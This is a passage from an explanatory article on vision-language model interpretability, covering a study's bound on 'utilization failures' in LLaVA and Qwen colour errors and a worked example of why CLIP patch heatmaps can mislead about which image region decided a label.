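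Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The paper calls these errors utilization failures because the model had the evidence but didn't use it successfully.

The classifiers can be wrong, so they also calculated a lower limit. In 15.6% of LLaVA's errors, the classifiers found at least one piece of evidence missing. To learn how often they notice when evidence is weak, Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object. The share of errors with missing evidence then rose to about 69%, going by the limit they report. They assume that when evidence is truly absent, the classifiers notice at least this often. If u is the true share of errors without the evidence, then

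0.69 · u ≤ 0.156

so u is at most about 22.5%, and at least 77.5% of the errors are utilization failures. For Qwen, the lower limit is 61.0%.

The assumption could fail when an object usually has one colour. A banana's image tokens might rank "yellow" above other colours because the language model associates the two words, even if the encoder had lost the colour in this picture. The classifiers would then detect evidence that didn't come from the image. The classifiers also use a human-drawn box to locate the right car, so an error counts as a utilization failure whether the model misreports that car's colour or looks at the wrong car.

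As a check, they increased the attention from every text token to the image tokens in the object's box, at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where they had found the evidence and 12% of those where they hadn't. The difference supports their diagnosis. But three quarters of the errors they attribute to unused evidence remained, so either extra attention isn't the right fix or some of the evidence wasn't there. Increasing attention to a random region of the same size would show how many corrections come from disturbing the model.

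Their review of earlier work cites a similar finding from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025), that information easily recovered from the middle layers of a vision encoder may have no influence on what the VLM predicts. In both cases, a classifier or a heatmap can look good on pictures where the model answers incorrectly.

A bright, well-placed heatmap for "red" on a traffic light doesn't guarantee that the model will answer "red". A wrong answer also doesn't mean that the encoder failed to capture the colour.

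### Why CLIP's contributions don't settle the matter

In the patch decomposition of CLIP, the patch scores are parts of the image-text match score, so no intervention is needed to show that the patches affect it. Claim 3 is therefore true by construction, at least for the direct contributions and with the attention weights fixed at their values for that image.

This doesn't establish that the right part of the picture decided the label, because CLIP chooses a label by comparing matches with several texts. Suppose that it has to choose between "a waterbird" and "a landbird" for a land bird standing in front of water. Adding up the patch scores for each part of the picture might give these invented numbers:

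| Part of the picture | Match with "a waterbird" | Match with "a landbird" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Water | 0.06 | 0.01 | +0.05 |
| Everything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.20 | +0.04 |

CLIP wrongly picks "a waterbird". The heatmap for that label is brightest on the bird, because the water's contribution is spread over many more patches. A suitable threshold could therefore outline the bird perfectly. But the water decided the label, since without its contribution "a landbird" would score higher, 0.19 to 0.18. Subtracting one label's heatmap from the other's, as Gandelsman and colleagues do when they compare two descriptions, would show this.

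Even after the subtraction, the difference map could be bright on the bird because the bird's patches took in information about the water in earlier layers. To rule this out, a user has to change the picture, for instance by pasting the same bird onto a forest and computing both matches again.
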